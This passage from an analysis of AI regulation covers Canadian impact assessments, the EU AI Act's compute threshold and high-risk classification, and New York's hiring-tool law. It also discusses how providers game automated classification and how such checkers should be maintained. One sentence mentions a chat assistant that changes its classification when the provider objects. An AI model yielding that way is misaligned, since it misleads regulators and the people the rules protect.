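Departments were slow to comply. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024 there were 22, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that nearly half were from the immigration department.

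That looks like very few next to the 409 systems in the federal AI register, which the government released in November 2025, but the two figures don't give a compliance rate. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of the registered systems are for internal use, and the register includes early projects as well as finished tools. Many of these systems probably don't support decisions that the Directive covers. But an internal tool can still influence such decisions, as the pay assistant does, so the number of missing assessments is unknown.

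In its 2024 review, the Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and that departments confirm their compliance in a signed report. To make answers more consistent, it has also written a guide, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists among its resources. Kaye found that assessments get better when people from different fields complete them together. There seems to be no direct test in which several teams score the same system independently. The experiments with copyright and bankruptcy law suggest that such teams would disagree, and when a score is near a threshold, disagreement over one answer is enough to change the level.

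Whether a system gets an outside check depends on its score. Level II systems need a peer review by at least one expert, but Level I systems need none. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a Level I benefit-claims tool that scored 30 points and required neither peer review nor public notice. If a department underestimates its risks and lands in Level I, it also avoids the review most likely to reveal the mistake.

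The questionnaire can also leave out what matters most to the people affected. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the immigration department's assessment of its visa triage system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The system sorts applications by risk level, which influences how officials process them. Applicants were preoccupied with waiting and uncertainty, which the researchers think the assessment doesn't adequately capture. The 2025 questions cover how long a decision's effects last, but not how long people wait for the decision. Reddit users may not be typical applicants, and the study can't show that the system belongs in a higher level, but it identifies a harm that the calculation would miss even if every answer were accurate.

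Before any scoring starts, somebody has to decide whether the Directive applies. The same immigration department uses Chinook, which condenses visa files so that officers can decide faster. Lawyers worry that officers rely on the summaries instead of reading the full applications. The department maintains that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel-based tool, not AI, and makes no decisions itself. Reevely (2021) reported in *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’* that an internal review in 2021 had already warned that the government's rules were too narrow.

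### A compute threshold for AI models

The AI Act contains a much simpler calculation for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 51, such a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Applying this standard requires extensive testing, so EU legislators added a presumption that a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

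For most language models, a developer can estimate the figure with one multiplication:

```
training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
```

Parameters are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The developer knows how many of each there are, usually before training begins, and doesn't need to interpret marketing material or predict harm. There are still some questions about which computation to include. A recital to the Act mentions fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main training run, so a developer close to the threshold has to keep records of all three. Most models are far below the threshold, so a rough estimate is enough for them.

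The number is much less reliable as a measure of what a model can do. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and reported that the largest version had 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek released its V3 model that December, and reported 14.8 trillion tokens and 37 billion active parameters per token:

```
Llama 3.1:    6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion  ≈  3.8 × 10^25
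DeepSeek-V3:  6 ×  37 billion × 14.8 trillion  ≈  3.3 × 10^24
```

The presumption applies to Llama 3.1, which is well above the threshold, but not to DeepSeek-V3, which is at about a third of it. Yet DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama 3.1 on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own comparison.

Such reversals are likely to continue. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computation, and they can train a small model on the output of a larger one. They can also let a trained model run longer on each question, which improves its answers without adding to its training total. A count of training operations also doesn't measure how many people use a model or how good its safeguards are.

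The threshold is still useful as a first filter. Models trained with far more computation tend to be more capable, so a regulator with limited staff can start with those above the threshold. Developers can also forecast how much computation training will use, so they can warn the regulator early. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it.

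EU legislators expected the threshold to misclassify some models on both sides of it. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It bases this decision on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. It can change the threshold too.

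In Kaplow's terms, this is a rule for ordinary cases with a standard for correcting it. If a model is above the threshold, its provider must persuade the Commission. If it is below, the Commission normally has to act first. The Article 6(3) exemption for high-risk systems is more generous to companies, because providers decide for themselves whether their products qualify. A program can do the calculation that starts the procedure for models, but it can't replace the argument that may follow.

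### Medical devices

The EU has used numbered rules to classify medical devices since 1993. The current Medical Device Regulation, from 2017, has 22 rules that place devices in class I, IIa, IIb or III, from lowest to highest risk. Many of the rules depend on physical facts, such as whether a device enters the body and how long it stays there. If several rules apply to one device, the strictest result counts, which gives programmers a clear way to resolve conflicts.

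Software is harder because it has no such physical features. Rule 11, which deals with it, looks roughly like this:

```
if it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment:
    III  if those decisions may cause death or irreversible harm
    IIb  if they may cause serious harm or a surgical intervention
    IIa  otherwise

if it monitors physiological processes:
    IIb  if changes in vital signs could mean immediate danger
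    IIa  otherwise

all other software:
    I
```

An app might examine a photograph of a mole and advise the user whether to see a doctor. Its manufacturer might argue for class IIa, because a doctor makes the diagnosis and most moles are harmless. An authority might prefer class III, because someone the app wrongly reassures could die of skin cancer. Both are applying the same rule to the same facts, but they disagree about how far to follow the consequences of a mistake, which the words "may cause" don't specify.

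There appear to be no public EU-wide figures on how often manufacturers and authorities disagree about a device's class. Under the Regulation, disputes between a manufacturer and the outside body that assesses its device go to a national authority. But the makers of class I software normally assess it themselves, so no outside body sees the file before the product goes on sale. A manufacturer that wrongly chose class I might learn of the mistake only after an inspection or a complaint. A low number of official disputes would therefore not show that most software is in the right class.

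This uncertainty carries over into the AI Act's Annex I route, which depends partly on whether a product needs an outside assessment. Medical software generally needs one from class IIa upwards, so someone has to apply Rule 11 first. A seemingly simple lookup can therefore require a difficult legal judgement under another law.

### Learning the classes from past decisions

Medical devices also have a large body of official classifications, which AI systems under the AI Act lack. In *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025) used such classifications to test whether computers can predict a device's class from its description. Their data came from China's medical regulator, which uses three classes, so the results don't measure performance on the EU rules. They kept 42,000 entries with complete descriptions from a register of more than four million, and used the official class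 as the right answer.

They trained several kinds of model on these examples. The best were a convolutional neural network, which looks for local patterns in its input, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They also gave two small language models a description and the names of the three classes, without any training examples:

| Model | Accuracy | Class I devices found | Class III devices found |
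|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| XGBoost | 86% | 26% | 87% |
| Logistic regression | 82% | 37% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 46% | 14% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 12% | 70% |

The neural network's 88% overall accuracy, the top figure, is doubtful. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the shares of devices a model correctly identifies in each class, so it can't be higher than the largest share. The neural network correctly identified 39%, 75% and 83% of the devices in the three classes, so its overall accuracy can't be 88% if the figures come from the same test. XGBoost's results are consistent, so its 86% is a safer estimate of what this method can do.

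All the models did badly on class I, the lowest-risk devices. XGBoost classified 86% of all devices correctly but missed about three-quarters of those in class I, so class I devices must have been rare in the test. A manufacturer of simple instruments who relied on the overall figure would badly overestimate the model's accuracy on its products. These mistakes err towards caution, because a misclassified class I device can only be placed in a higher class.

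The language models' scores are weak evidence about such models in general. Han and colleagues give the size of this test as 1,000 devices in one part of the paper and 10 in another. Both models were small even by 2025 standards, and the prompt left out the classification rules, much like the AI Act benchmark in which a model had to guess what "limited risk" meant. A current model given the rules would probably do much better.

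A model trained on past decisions also doesn't need to learn the legal reasons for them. Han and colleagues found that, in their logistic regression model, "version" strongly indicated class II and "box" class III. They suggest that "version" points to software and "box" to the control units of complex equipment. Such clues can work well for familiar products, but neither word relates to how much harm a device can cause. The model might miss a dangerous new device whose maker described it in different words. *Toward Automated Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which combined text and images to classify devices, warns against applying results from a single source of data to other regulators.

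## Can providers game an automated classification?

If a medical device manufacturer knew that the word "box" pushed a model towards the highest-risk class, it could call its box a "housing" and might get a lower class for the same device. Explicit rules can be gamed in a similar way, because anyone who can read them can work out which answers lead to the cheapest category. AI providers have a reason to try, since one high-risk product can cost a small company more than €200,000 in the first year.

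### When a new description pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats classification as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads the rule and can then change the facts Jury will look at, but each change has a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant gains by turning a rejection into an acceptance if the change costs less than 2.

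Hardt and colleagues use school admissions as an example. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose its pupils. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their goal.

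A provider can make the same comparison. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and has three options, with invented costs:

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Meet the high-risk requirements | €250,000 |
| Remove the ranking and sell only a CV formatter | €150,000 in lost sales |
| Keep the ranking and rewrite the description | €20,000 |

If the company considers only these costs, it will rewrite the description.

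The school could respond by raising its threshold. If it wants families with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 40 more to get a place, it can ask for 140. That deters a family that started with 90 books, but it also makes a family that started with 100 buy 40 it doesn't need. Legislators could likewise tighten the conditions of an exemption, but this would burden honest providers who met the old ones. Raising a threshold works only if each step towards it takes more money or effort, and rewording a product's description takes about the same effort however far it moves the product from a high-risk use.

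When the cost of gaming a rule is simple, like the price of books, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method of finding a nearly optimal rule. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable, under a standard assumption. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning no small adjustment would improve them. Legislators don't choose rules by computer search, so the practical lesson for them is only that no general recipe exists for a rule that nobody can game.

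### Removing a feature, renaming it or denying it

The company with the ranking tool could reach a lower category in three ways. It could delete the ranking function, which would remove the risk the law addresses. It could rename "candidate ranking" as "application insights" without changing the product. Or it could answer "no" when a compliance checker asks whether the tool evaluates people.

Legislators should want companies to delete the ranking function, but Hardt and colleagues' model doesn't account for real changes like this. It judges each decision by the person's original facts, so accepting someone who has really improved counts as a mistake. A questionnaire has the opposite problem, because a company that removed the ranking and one that kept it but lied would both answer "no."

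Renaming is the hardest tactic to judge. The category depends on the system's intended purpose, which the AI Act defines by what the provider writes and says about it, so an edit to a sales page can change the legal facts. Sometimes it should, as when a provider stops selling to recruiters and tells customers not to use the product for hiring. That provider has changed the intended purpose without changing the code. The edit is evasion only if the same customers keep buying the same product for the same use.

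### How far providers can choose the purpose

The AI Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in Article 3(13) gives providers a second reason to word the intended purpose carefully. The European Commission's draft guidelines place such misuse outside the intended purpose by definition, so a provider may expect customers to use its product for hiring and still call this misuse. A customer that uses it for hiring can take on the provider's duties, as in the earlier example of a repurposed language model. Under Article 25, a provider that has clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one doesn't have to hand over its documentation. Rewording can move the duties to a company less able to meet them.

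Providers have a similar choice in part of the Annex I route, because the European Parliament and Council let them determine whether a system has a safety function. A manufacturer might therefore present a pressure monitor as "performance optimisation". But this doesn't help the manufacturer if the monitor's failure would endanger people, which an engineer can test. The Annex III route has no equivalent test. The profiling rule can defeat an exemption, but it can't bring a product under Annex III if its provider never intended an Annex III use.

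The Commission's main answer, in paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, is to disregard any exclusion that the provider's other materials contradict. Any limits must be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials". For its exclusion to count, the firm that sells a "meeting assistant for HR teams" would have to take down the video in which the product ranks candidates, and would lose one of its best ways of reaching recruiters.

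Paragraph 12 makes gaming harder by relying on something a provider needs for its business. Hardt and colleagues use the same idea in an experiment with spam on a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change the wording of a message, but removing the link to malware would defeat its purpose. Their classifier accounted for this difference, and it outperformed a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming.

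Sales material is less essential than a malware link, though. A company well known to recruiters may not need to mention recruitment, and its customers may understand what "talent insights" means. If all its documents clearly and consistently exclude hiring, an authority has little basis to object under paragraph 12.

### Could software compare the documents?

Software could do much of what paragraph 12 requires. A language model can read the manual, terms of service, website and video transcripts, list the uses each describes, and quote conflicting passages. For the meeting assistant, it would put the clause that excludes recruitment next to the part of the video that shows ranked candidates. A person would then decide whether the video "effectively" promotes the excluded use.

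A developer could test such a program by planting contradictions in consistent sets of documents and counting how many the program finds. The test should also include harmless conflicts, such as an old manual that mentions a removed feature, because otherwise a program that flags everything would score well.

The bigger difficulty is that a provider uploading its own documents can leave out evidence, such as promises sales staff made on the telephone or slides they prepared for a single customer. An inspector could look for evidence elsewhere, for example in archived web pages, customer reviews and public tenders.

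Providers can also run the same software on their own documents before an inspection and remove every contradiction it finds. An inspector can then infer much less from the documents' consistency. This may still do some good, because a company that deletes its advertising to recruiters will probably sell to fewer of them.

### What happened in New York

New York City has tried letting companies decide whether a law covers their AI tools. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit, publish the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

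*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 had posted a notice.

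These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a report may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have hidden the report in an obscure place, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. The study's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance". The sample also came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

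The researchers then emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but an outsider couldn't check, because whether the law applied depended on how much weight managers gave the tool's output. Two employers using identical software could therefore have different duties. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer explaining that, in its opinion, the tool wasn't covered.

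Other employers stopped using such tools, at least for jobs in New York. One told the researchers that it still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some had given them up altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. An applicant can't tell from an employer's website whether it stopped using the tool or kept it and found a reason not to report it.

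The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suspiciously few of these ratios, only nine, were below 0.8, a common warning level for discrimination in the United States. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while publishing the result could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

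### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcement. Its commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department that enforces the law had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The auditors also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

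All 32 companies had published an audit, so this comparison couldn't reveal employers that had wrongly decided the law didn't cover them. To find those employers, inspectors have to look beyond complaints and published reports. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that offers bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but refused to set up a process for finding such cases itself. The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, although it had hardly looked for any.

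The department may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

*Null Compliance* recommends defining a law's scope by the system's purpose, regardless of how each employer says it uses the output. The AI Act already does this for Annex III uses, so a CV-ranking tool stays in the category even if an employer gives its scores little weight. The Article 6(3) exemption partly brings the New York problem back, because it depends on whether a system materially influences decisions. The profiling rule prevents providers of ranking tools from claiming that their systems don't, but providers of search, summary and document-sorting tools can still try.

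### Registering exempt systems

The Commission wanted the 2026 amendment to abolish the registration requirement for exempt systems, but Parliament and Council kept it. Providers must also document in advance why they consider a system exempt, and the law firm Lewis Silkin warns that they can't decide this retroactively.

New York has no central register, so researchers had to search hundreds of websites. The EU database will give authorities a list of companies that claim the exemption. Competitors and campaigners can read most of it, but entries on law enforcement and migration go into a section the public can't see.

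However, only providers that admit to an Annex III use have to register. A company that describes its ranking tool as "application insights" and concludes that it has no such use never appears in the database. Registration may even encourage this, since claiming to be outside Annex III avoids the attention that claiming the exemption draws. Authorities will therefore need other sources, such as app stores and trade fairs, to find products that should be registered.

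### Random checks

Inspections change the provider's calculation. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add them to the game between Jury and Contestant. In a simple version of their model, the full price of gaming is:

```
cost of the change + chance of detection × loss if caught
```

Suppose the company with the ranking tool would lose €1 million if an authority caught it, counting the fine, the overdue compliance work and lost customers. Its other options still cost €150,000 for removing the ranking and €250,000 for meeting the requirements:

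| Chance of detection | Expected cost of rewording | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €20,000 | Reword |
| 5% | €70,000 | Reword |
| 13% | €150,000 | Reword or remove the ranking |
| 20% | €220,000 | Remove the ranking |

If ranking were the company's only product and the company couldn't remove it, rewording would be cheaper than compliance until the chance of detection reached 23%. Existing models that rely on the classification rule alone have to ignore facts that people can easily fake, or give them less weight. Inspections let an authority keep using such facts, including a provider's description of its product.

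Inspectors sometimes accuse honest companies, so more inspection isn't always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best level of inspection is the lowest one that deters gaming. They also find that an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, whereas society does better with frequent checks and milder penalties. A regulator with a small staff and the power to impose large fines could easily drift towards rare checks and severe penalties.

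The chance of detection also depends on how good the inspectors are. If all 17 problems that the state auditors found in New York were real, the city's reviewers had noticed at most about 6% of them. At that rate, the ranking tool's provider would still be better off rewording even if inspectors checked every company. The model also assumes that companies know the odds and base their decisions on them, but many small providers will misclassify their systems by mistake.

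Random checks also let an authority estimate how many exempt systems are in the wrong category. If it examines 100 randomly chosen exempt systems and finds 20 misclassified, it can estimate that the true share is between 12% and 28%. Complaints can't produce such an estimate because they come from an unrepresentative set of cases. The results of random checks would also give developers of classifiers some of the official classifications they lack.

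### Evidence and repeated attempts

Many compliance checkers ask yes-or-no questions, which are easy to answer falsely. A checker could instead ask for a screenshot of what a recruiter sees, a sample of the system's output and the current sales presentation. A provider that wants to hide that its system ranks candidates would have to forge a document, which takes more effort. An inspector could later compare the forgery with the real product.

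Requests for evidence have to be specific. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules largely let the auditor decide how to examine a hiring tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can also leave certain historical data out of an audit if they disclose the choice. An EU questionnaire that asked only for "supporting documents" would give providers similar freedom to send whatever looks best.

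Providers can also keep trying until they get the answer they want. Suppose a language model wrongly returns "not high-risk" for 10% of the ways of describing a particular system. If the errors are independent, a provider that tries ten descriptions has a 65% chance of getting at least one favourable result:

```
1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65
```

With explicit rules, a provider can change one answer at a time until the category changes. A chat assistant that changes its classification when the provider objects is even easier to game.

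A log of earlier attempts would expose this pattern, but honest users also change their answers after misreading a question, consulting an engineer or redesigning the product. The checker could require a reason whenever a new answer lowers the category, and store it with the result. This would work only for a tool that providers have to use for an official filing. Otherwise, they can experiment on any of the dozens of other checkers online and enter only the successful answers in the official one. Logging every visit could also discourage small companies from asking for help.

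### Secret tests and anti-avoidance rules

Keeping the test secret would make it harder to game, but Hardt and colleagues don't regard secrecy as a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions. A more basic objection to a secret test for a legal category is that the rule of law requires that people can find out their duties before they act. A company can't plan for duties that depend on a hidden formula, or properly challenge a wrong result. An authority can still keep secret which companies it will inspect next and how it chooses them, as tax authorities often do, because this doesn't hide what the law requires.

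Tax law also has a way to deal with companies that follow a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. Under a 2016 EU directive, tax authorities ignore a company's arrangement if one of its main purposes is to gain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law, and the company has no valid commercial reason for it that reflects economic reality. A similar rule for AI would let authorities ignore a new product description if the provider wrote it mainly to escape the high-risk category and still sells the same product to the same customers for the same use.

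The AI Act already contains part of an anti-avoidance rule. Article 80 lets authorities re-examine systems that providers have exempted under Article 6(3), and provides for fines if a provider misclassified a system to avoid the requirements. The Court of Justice also treats the ban on abusing EU law as a general principle, which an authority might be able to invoke against a provider that claims its system has no Annex III use.

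A program could collect evidence for an anti-avoidance case. It might detect that a provider rewrote its website a week after a checker returned "high-risk", while the software and customer list stayed the same. But motive alone can't decide the case, because a provider that deletes its ranking function may also do so only to avoid the high-risk duties. Someone has to judge whether the change made any difference to the job applicants.

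## What happens to the code when the law or the AI system changes?

EU legislators have changed the law since August 2024. A program that encoded the AI Act correctly then and was never updated would now give companies wrong dates, miss two bans and send machinery makers to the wrong rules.

### How correct code becomes wrong

The most visible cause is an amendment, which a programmer can find by comparing the old text with the new one.

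The meaning of the law can also change while its wording stays the same. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption if it meets one of the conditions. If the Court of Justice later required separate proof that the system poses no significant risk, programs built on the draft would be wrong. Such changes may be more common than amendments. Legislators have amended the Act once, while the Commission has published final or draft guidelines on prohibited practices, the definition of an AI system, high-risk classification and transparency.

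The code may also have to change when other laws do. The AI Act takes its definitions of profiling and personal data from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice held that data with codes in place of names are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. The case did not concern AI, but the answer to "Does the system process personal data?" may now depend on whether a company can work out who the codes stand for. The new ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material depends on a 2011 directive and on defences in national law, so a complete encoding would have to keep up with changes in the criminal law of 27 countries.

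Finally, the AI system or its use can change while the relevant laws stay the same. For example, a company may add a score to its CV formatter.

### What the 2026 amendment does to an old encoding

Even the amendment's adoption date is easy to get wrong. The European Parliament's implementation timeline lists 29 May 2026 as the date Parliament and the Council adopted it. According to the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, however, Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council decided on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed on 8 July. The Journal published the amendment on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III uses would have started to apply.

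Drafts are an even worse source of rules to encode. Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the AI Act mostly doesn't apply directly. A negotiating document from the Council of the EU (2026) records no support for this among national governments, and the final text moved only the machinery law. A programmer who had encoded Parliament's version would have had to undo most of the work.

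Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That is fair for a company selling a CV-ranking tool, which is high-risk under both versions of the AI Act. But small legal changes can break a program. The amending law makes 43 numbered changes to the Act, and an independent summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, condenses them to 11.

The application dates are the easiest to correct. In the pseudocode below, a minus marks a line to delete and a plus marks a line to add:

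```
- annex_iii_rules_start = 2 August 2026
+ annex_iii_rules_start = 2 December 2027
- annex_i_rules_start   = 2 August 2027
+ annex_i_rules_start   = 2 August 2028
```

The 2024 text exempted high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until their design changed significantly. The amended Article 111(2) replaces that date with the date when Chapter III starts to apply. There are now two such dates, one for each route to high-risk status, so the program has to choose the cut-off by route. If a system is high-risk by both routes, the earlier date is the safer choice.

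For machinery, the programmer has to move an entry from one list to another:

```
- section_a = {machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices, ...}
- section_b = {aviation, cars, ships, ...}
+ section_a = {toys, lifts, medical devices, ...}
+ section_b = {aviation, cars, ships, ..., machinery}
```

Deleting machinery from the code would be wrong, because an AI safety component in an industrial robot can still be high-risk. Leaving it in Section A would also be wrong, because the program would apply the AI Act's requirements directly to the manufacturer. The European Parliament and Council instead told the Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Read literally, the amended Article 2(2) applies only Article 6(1) to Section B products, and not the new paragraphs 1a to 1c on safety components and outside assessment. Legislators probably didn't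 intend that, but a programmer has to decide whether to encode the literal reading.

The new bans need new inputs as well as new values:

```
+ if date >= 2 December 2026 and can_make_banned_material:
+     if role == provider:
+         banned = made_for_that_purpose
+                  or (outcome_is_foreseeable_and_reproducible
+                      and not has_adequate_safeguards)
+     if role == deployer:
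+         banned = uses_it_for_that_purpose
```

A single "prohibited" value for each system is therefore no longer enough, and the input `can_make_banned_material` combines several questions. For intimate images, for example, its value depends on whether the picture is realistic, whether it shows an identifiable person, and whether that person gave explicit consent.

The test for a "safety component" keeps its old form, but one of its terms now has a definition:

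```
  safety_component = safety_function or failure_endangers
+ safety_function  = its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks
+                    to the health and safety of people or property
```

Paragraphs 1a to 1c of Article 6 then need their own rules. Anyone copying the definition from a website should check which version they have. The *Article 3* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the new and old definitions together. This helps human readers, but a language model given the page's plain text could apply the old definition.

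The amendment also introduced a company category, the "small mid-cap", which is too large to count as a small or medium-sized company but has fewer than 750 employees. For most breaches, its maximum fine is now the lower of the two statutory figures instead of the higher. If such a company has a turnover of €100 million and breaches a high-risk duty, its maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3 million. For a prohibited practice, the maximum remains €35 million, so a program can't treat small mid-caps as small companies.

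### Changes the Act plans for

The Commission's yearly review covers the bans as well as Annex III. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the Commission had missed the first deadline, in August 2025. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is dated 20 May 2026, about nine months late, so a programmer can't rely on the legal timetable to know when to look for changes.

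After a review, only Parliament and Council can change the bans, but the Commission can amend Annex III itself through a delegated act. The act takes effect unless Parliament or Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can add a use within one of the eight existing areas if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed, and it can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. Adding a new area would require ordinary legislation.

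The Commission can also add or modify conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption if solid evidence shows that some systems with an Annex III use are harmless. It must delete a condition if the evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. These powers run until August 2029 and renew automatically unless Parliament or Council objects.

Programmers can prepare for this by storing the uses and conditions as lists with dates, instead of writing `a or b or c or d` into the code:

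```
exempt = meets any condition in conditions_in_force(date)
         and not profiles_people
```

If the Commission deleted condition (d), on preparatory tasks, every system that depended on it would become high-risk when the change took effect. The EU database could help to find these systems because providers still have to state which condition they rely on, although the amendment removed the summary of their reasons from the registration form.

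The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product laws give enough protection to replace some of the AI Act's duties. This won't change any system's category, but it will change which duties follow from a high-risk result for some manufacturers.

### Keeping the code in the same structure as the law

Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, recommend that every rule in a program come from only one identifiable unit of the law, such as a paragraph, though a paragraph may need several rules. They call this isomorphism. When legislators amend a paragraph, the programmer can then find and replace its rules without changing the others.

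*The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) illustrates the problem with an old British pension for people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948. One section of the law grants the pension, and another sets the age at 65 for men and 60 for women. When the paper was written, an experienced clerk could simply have accepted men over 108 and women over 103. This shortcut gives the right answers, but it combines both sections with the current date, so it needs correcting every July. If Parliament changed the pensionable age, a programmer searching the code for 65 or 60 would not find the rule that needed changing.

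Marek Sergot, who had worked on the Nationality Act program, objected that repeated amendments often leave a statute in such a mess that code with the same structure would be a mess too. Bench-Capon and Coenen reply that legislators will keep amending the messy text, so a programmer who has tidied it up must work out the tidy version again after each amendment.

A program that leaves out paragraphs 1a and 1b, which are now in Article 6, still gives the right result in nearly every case. But if legislators later narrowed paragraph 1b, the shorter program would have no rule to change. Writing the two paragraphs as separate rules adds a few lines of code and makes that edit simple.

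Other researchers had objected that a useful program also needs expert knowledge, which doesn't correspond to any paragraph of the law. Bench-Capon and Coenen answer that in administrative work much of this knowledge is written down as guidance, so programmers can encode it separately in the same way. For the AI Act, this means keeping rules from the Regulation separate from rules based on the draft guidelines. When the Commission publishes the final guidelines, the programmer can replace the rules based on the draft without changing those from the Regulation.

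They also worked on a tool that followed links from the legal text to the code and put a warning triangle beside each rule whose source had changed. The EU's numbering of its laws keeps such links fairly stable. When legislators deleted machinery from point 1 of Section A, they left that number unused, so lifts are still point 4.

### Dated versions and tests

A program shouldn't overwrite an old rule when the law changes, because someone may still need to check an old decision. It can keep both versions:

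```
annex_iii_rules_start:
    2 August 2026     in the text in force until 26 July 2026
    2 December 2027   in the text in force since 27 July 2026
```

Software sometimes needs to record more than the dates when a law was valid. Bench-Capon and colleagues found this in their work on Supplementary Benefit, where an official might refuse a claim and an appeal might later establish that the claimant had been entitled all along. A program had to record both when someone was entitled and when officials decided this. A company classifying its AI system should likewise store its answers, the version of the law and guidelines it used, and the date. An inspector can then distinguish a mistake from a reasonable answer that later guidance overturned.

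Programmers normally rerun regression tests after every edit. These are cases with known answers that show whether the edit broke something. Until there are official decisions on Article 6, developers can use the Commission's examples as tests and mark them provisional. Bench-Capon and Coenen warn against simply collecting old cases. Each test should exercise a known part of the code, so that a failure shows the programmer where to look.

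A few tests would cover much of the 2026 amendment:

| Test case | Under the 2024 text | Under the amended text |
|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool for private employers, first sold in March 2027, design unchanged | Must meet the high-risk requirements | Exempt until its design changes significantly |
| Robot with an AI safety component that needs outside assessment | High-risk, AI Act's requirements apply directly | High-risk, requirements come through machinery law |
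| App for undressing people in photos without consent, sold on 3 December 2026 | No specific ban | Prohibited |
| Small mid-cap with €100 million turnover breaks a high-risk duty | Fine of up to €15 million | Fine of up to €3 million |
| Category of the CV-ranking tool | High-risk | High-risk |

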